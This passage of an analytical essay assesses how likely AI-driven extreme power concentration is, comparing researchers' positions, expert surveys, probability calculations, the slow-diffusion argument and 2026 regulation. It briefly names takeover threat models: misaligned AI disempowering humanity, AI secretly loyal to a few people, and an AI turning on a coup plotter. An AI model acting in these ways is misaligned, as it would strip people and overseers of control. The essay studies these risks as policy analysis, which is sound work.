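Hardly anyone defends all four with equal confidence. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours, comes closest to an overall assessment. It calls the probability "high enough to be very concerning" but also "far from guaranteed", and gives no number. The table compares this view with the other main positions.

| | AI replaces people | Control concentrates or leaves human hands | Opponents act too late | The result lasts |
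|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Accept, if AI keeps improving | Accept that it could leave human hands | Fear it, because states and culture weaken too | Accept as a possibility |
| Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar | Need it only for soldiers, officials and engineers | Accept, if AI is loyal to a few people or only they have access | Leave open, and propose safeguards | Mostly leave open |
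| Christiano | Accepts | Expects it if alignment fails, doubts it otherwise | Expects badly aimed reforms | Accepts |
| Critch | Accepts | Accepts, because of competition | Expects rivals to fail to agree | Accepts, up to extinction |
| Shulman | Accepts | Doubts that large states would lose control by drift | Doubts it, because honest AI advisers would warn leaders | Thinks it feasible |
| 80,000 Hours | Expects it for much work, unsure about all of it | Thinks some of the causes "decently likely" | Leaves open | Thinks it would probably be hard to reverse |

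The least certain part of the scenario is whether opponents will act too late. Many of these authors are trying to prevent that, so if their warnings work, their scenarios will look wrong in hindsight.

Hadshar's article also lists reasons why power might stay distributed. AI might turn out less capable than many people expect, or speed up its own development too little to give one company a lasting lead. People who are powerful today would resist newcomers. Fear of misalignment could also deter coups, because a plotter might suspect that his AI would turn on him.

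The article also gives reasons to doubt that one country could outgrow all the others combined. That country would need to start with more than half of the world's output (none now has more than about a quarter), give up some gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading.

### What the published numbers measure

The estimate that looks most relevant comes from a late 2025 survey of 272 experts, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The survey covered 24 kinds of risk over three rounds, so that the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, they gave an 18% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", or 11% if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

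But the 18% also covers outcomes other than extreme power concentration, because a risk counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as "authoritarian lock-in". A hundred billion dollars is about 0.1% of the world's yearly output, and companies could cause losses of that size without taking away anyone's vote. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equivalent. The experts also gave every one of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe even with precautions, which suggests either that they were very pessimistic or that the threshold is fairly easy to reach.

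*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel of experts and experienced forecasters a narrower question: how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian? The Economist Intelligence Unit, which grades countries' political systems, currently puts two in that category, China and Russia. The median expert expected the number to stay about the same until 2040. But if AI progressed rapidly, the median expert saw roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three would. This question is closer to the subject, but an authoritarian government can still depend on its soldiers and taxpayers, and it can still fall.

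| Source | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | 18%, or 11% with precautions | Catastrophic harm from centralised power or unfairly shared benefits by 2030 |
| *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* | About 25% | Two more of the ten largest economies becoming authoritarian by 2040, if AI progress is rapid |
| Critch | At least 10% | Competing groups giving up control of their technology this century until humanity dies out |
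| Critch | About 3% | A takeover by a single power |
| Caplan | 5% | A totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand |

These figures cannot be averaged, because they concern different events over different periods. The views of Forethought's researchers are also hard to convert into a probability. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson said that he did not think a power grab by a small group was "a kind of science-fiction scenario", partly because democracy has been the exception in history. That is a reason to take the risk seriously, but it is compatible with a probability of 2% or 40%.

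Other surveys address single premises of the scenario. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, the same researchers gave an even chance only by 2116. The two events are similar, so the 69-year gap shows how much the answers depend on the wording. The survey also predates most of the recent progress. As for soldiers, 80,000 Hours cites forecasters who saw a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030.

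Experts are split on how many actors will be able to build the most advanced AI. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal, 2026) reports a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Of its 362 respondents, mostly foreign policy specialists in North America, 46% expected only two or three actors to have this ability in 2035, while 54% expected dozens. Only 10% answered near the middle. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over.

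Even if only two or three developers led the field, governments could still have authority over them. But in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, also by Brandt and Segal, 75% of respondents expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over the state.

### Multiplying the premises

One way to get an overall probability is to estimate the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, and then multiply the estimates. To use invented values, someone who gives the four premises 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 gets about 5%, while someone who gives them 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 gets about 20%. These two people differ by only 0.2 on each premise, but one thinks the outcome is about four times as likely as the other does.

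In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises about AI systems disempowering humanity by 2070 and got about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. Critics of such calculations, notably Eliezer Yudkowsky, argue that splitting an event into many steps makes it look too unlikely, because people tend to forget that the later steps are more likely if the earlier ones have happened.

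Suppose, for example, that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow:

| | Replacement | Control | Late opposition | Permanence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 30.9% |
| Slow progress | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1% |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 15.5% |

The average values for the premises are the same as those of the more optimistic person above. Multiplying these averages gives 5%, but the average of the two products is more than 15% because the premises tend to be true together. For example, fast progress would help a leader pull ahead and also give opponents less time.

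One premise coming true could also make another less likely. If AI replaced millions of workers, the layoffs might alarm people into acting. If this lowered the chance that opponents act too late from 0.4 to 0.2, the 5% result would fall to 2.4%.

The calculation also assumes a single route, but a coup, a gradual loss of influence and a takeover by misaligned AI could each end opposition. Three independent routes with a 5% chance each would give about a 14% chance of at least one happening. If all three happened only under the same conditions, the combined chance could be as low as 5%. Inventing more routes can easily inflate the total, so a new one should count only if it could succeed where the others fail.

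So the multiplication is most useful for finding where two people disagree. Someone who thinks AI will spread slowly and someone who thinks voters will stop it may both arrive at 5%, but different evidence would change their minds.

### The case for slow change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known argument against the first premise. They consider AI important, and compare it to electricity and the internet. They mainly argue that inventing a capability, building a useful product from it and getting people to reorganise their work around it are separate steps, and that the last is usually slow. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers.

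Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an AI tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it at a hospital. Failures like this lead organisations to test new systems and keep people in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their work specifying what AI should do and supervising it, which would leave many people in a position to refuse to cooperate.

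If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will transform society gradually, opponents would have decades to strike, vote and pass laws. They recommend resilience, meaning many overlapping defences that let a society absorb failures and recover. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few approved developers, because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They take concentration of power seriously, but expect it to come from policy and ordinary commercial advantage rather than a sudden leap in capability.

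The best reply is that the scenario does not always require AI to spread through the whole economy. A head of state who wants to stop soldiers from refusing orders needs AI only in the army. AI companies can also use their own systems in research without waiting for cautious customers to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor later conceded part of this in an article written with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who expect much faster progress. Both sides agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people do would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon, and that governments should watch for secret, runaway progress inside companies.

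Evidence from 2026 partly supports each side. Hyundai does not expect humanoids in its future factories until 2032, which fits slow diffusion. Chatbots spread much faster, and 55% of the respondents Brandt and Segal describe used language models at work every day, though daily use does not make a worker replaceable. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* notes that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release for a time. It did so for safety, but this gave a few people capabilities that everyone else lacked. Slow diffusion is therefore a good reason to doubt that most people will soon lose their leverage as workers, but a weaker reason to dismiss a coup.

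### Does losing control have to be a catastrophe?

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that people might permanently lose influence over the future while remaining numerous and prosperous. But they argue that handing decisions to AI does not show that the loss is permanent, because people may still be able to overrule the systems, replace them or change the institutions that use them. To show permanence, one would have to explain why people no longer had any realistic way to regain influence.

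The same reasoning applies to human rulers. If a few people control the best AI, that is evidence for the second premise only. A small group might run an economy for twenty years and then lose a war, split or give way to protests. Sienicki and Sienicki add that neither a low estimated chance of recovery nor a failure to recover by a certain date would prove that recovery is impossible.

This is a useful correction to writers who jump from "AI does most of the work" to "nobody can ever change anything". It is less useful for deciding what to do, because permanence could be proved only when it was too late to act. Twenty years of unaccountable rule would also be terrible for the people living under it. Extreme power concentration, as defined at the start, does not need to be permanent, so the fourth premise can be dropped. Doing so raises the probability from 5% to about 10% in one invented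 calculation and from 20% to about 29% in the other.

Concentrated power might also not be catastrophic. 80,000 Hours points out that AI could make everyone rich, and that rulers who felt completely secure would have less reason to torture dissidents or restrict speech. It does not find these arguments very convincing, because such rulers would also have less reason to keep their promises. Equatorial Guinea's poor record with its oil money suggests the doubt is justified.

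In 2026, at least, people still had ways to take control back. Voters rejected several candidates whom the AI industry supported. On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order shows that a state could still overrule a leading developer at short notice, but also that restoring control over a company can mean giving a government more control.

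### The charge of distraction

Some critics object less to the scenario's premises than to the attention they receive. In March 2023 the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI. They said the letter focused on hypothetical future risks and ignored harms that companies were already causing, including exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power in a few hands. On this view, asking whether machines will one day make dissent useless treats corporate power as a future problem and flatters AI companies by suggesting that their products are nearly omnipotent.

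The critics are right that existing power should come first wherever it and the scenario compete for attention. The clearest harms to dissent in earlier sections came from governments and companies using fairly ordinary technology, such as facial recognition and linked police databases, none of which required an AI that could outperform people at everything.

But the two concerns overlap more than the objection implies. If AI companies already have too much influence over legislators, they can more easily block rules that would limit their power later. Most remedies for the distant scenario, such as whistleblower protection, independent audits and limits on surveillance, would also help now. Brandt and Segal found that regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the bodies meant to oversee them, was already one of their respondents' main concerns.

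Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms, in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI as a threat to human existence made participants more worried about that threat, but not less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is fairly good evidence about the public, but legislators have limited time, so a hearing about distant risks could still displace one about surveillance. There was little sign of this in the 2026 American midterms, because the backlash against the AI industry drew heavily on data centres and other things already happening.

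### Are opponents acting in time?

Most Americans want tighter rules on AI. In a March 2026 poll that Brandt and Segal cite, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate it. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% wanted rules on safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. But many people who tell a pollster that something is a problem never raise it with a politician, and the midterm polls showed that AI did not rank high among voters' concerns.

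Opposition to data centres is stronger evidence, because it has cost companies money. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, estimated that American projects worth $64 billion were blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Its estimate for the next three months alone was $98 billion. Much of this was for projects that were delayed rather than blocked, and developers can often build elsewhere. After Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large project in August 2025, the developer tried to build on the same site through the county, with a cooling system that needed less water.

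The Tucson case also shows that many local opponents object to water use, noise and higher electricity bills. A company can address these objections without sharing any control over AI. Residents who win a better cooling system do benefit, but they have also used up leverage that could have served a broader demand. Still, building AI requires land, power and permits, so local communities can obstruct it in a way they could not obstruct software.

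Legislation has moved in both directions:

| Place | What passed | What lawmakers blocked, weakened or left out |
|---|---|---|
| California | A 2025 law requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with protection for whistleblowers | The governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 |
| New York | A 2025 law requiring large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours | The governor obtained changes that weakened the bill before signing it |
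| European Union | The 2024 AI Act, which bans some uses, such as social scoring | The act exempts military and national security uses, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing its rules for high-risk systems |
| South Korea | A general AI law in force since January 2026 | The maximum fine is 30 million won, less than a third of the yearly cost of one Hyundai worker |

In the United States, Congress may still override the state laws, and the White House accord is voluntary. Even the employees who signed the July letter asked only for the means to slow down.

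So opponents are acting, but mostly not on the things the scenario depends on. The Californian law would help employees expose a secret loyalty in an AI system. But none of the laws in the table specifies whose orders a military AI system should follow, and the European one doesn't cover armies at all. The laws also don't give people who lose their jobs any new leverage.

More rules are likely. The median expert in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June order against Anthropic did not count as such a restriction because the company's models were already public. Restricting a release could prevent a disaster, but it would not necessarily distribute power, since the developer and the government could keep using the system themselves.

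The experts Brandt and Segal surveyed had modest expectations of protest. A majority (54%) thought large protests against AI would have minimal effect on how many actors can build it. Respondents were more hopeful about governance, with 44% expecting protests to make it more coherent and 35% expecting little effect. More than 70% thought a serious accident would make governance more coherent. Only 5% believed that domestic institutions were keeping up with AI.

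An accident might well lead to better rules on accidents, but people losing their leverage would probably not look like an accident, especially if they were getting richer. The nearest equivalent would be mass layoffs, after which the people laid off could still vote and protest but could no longer strike.
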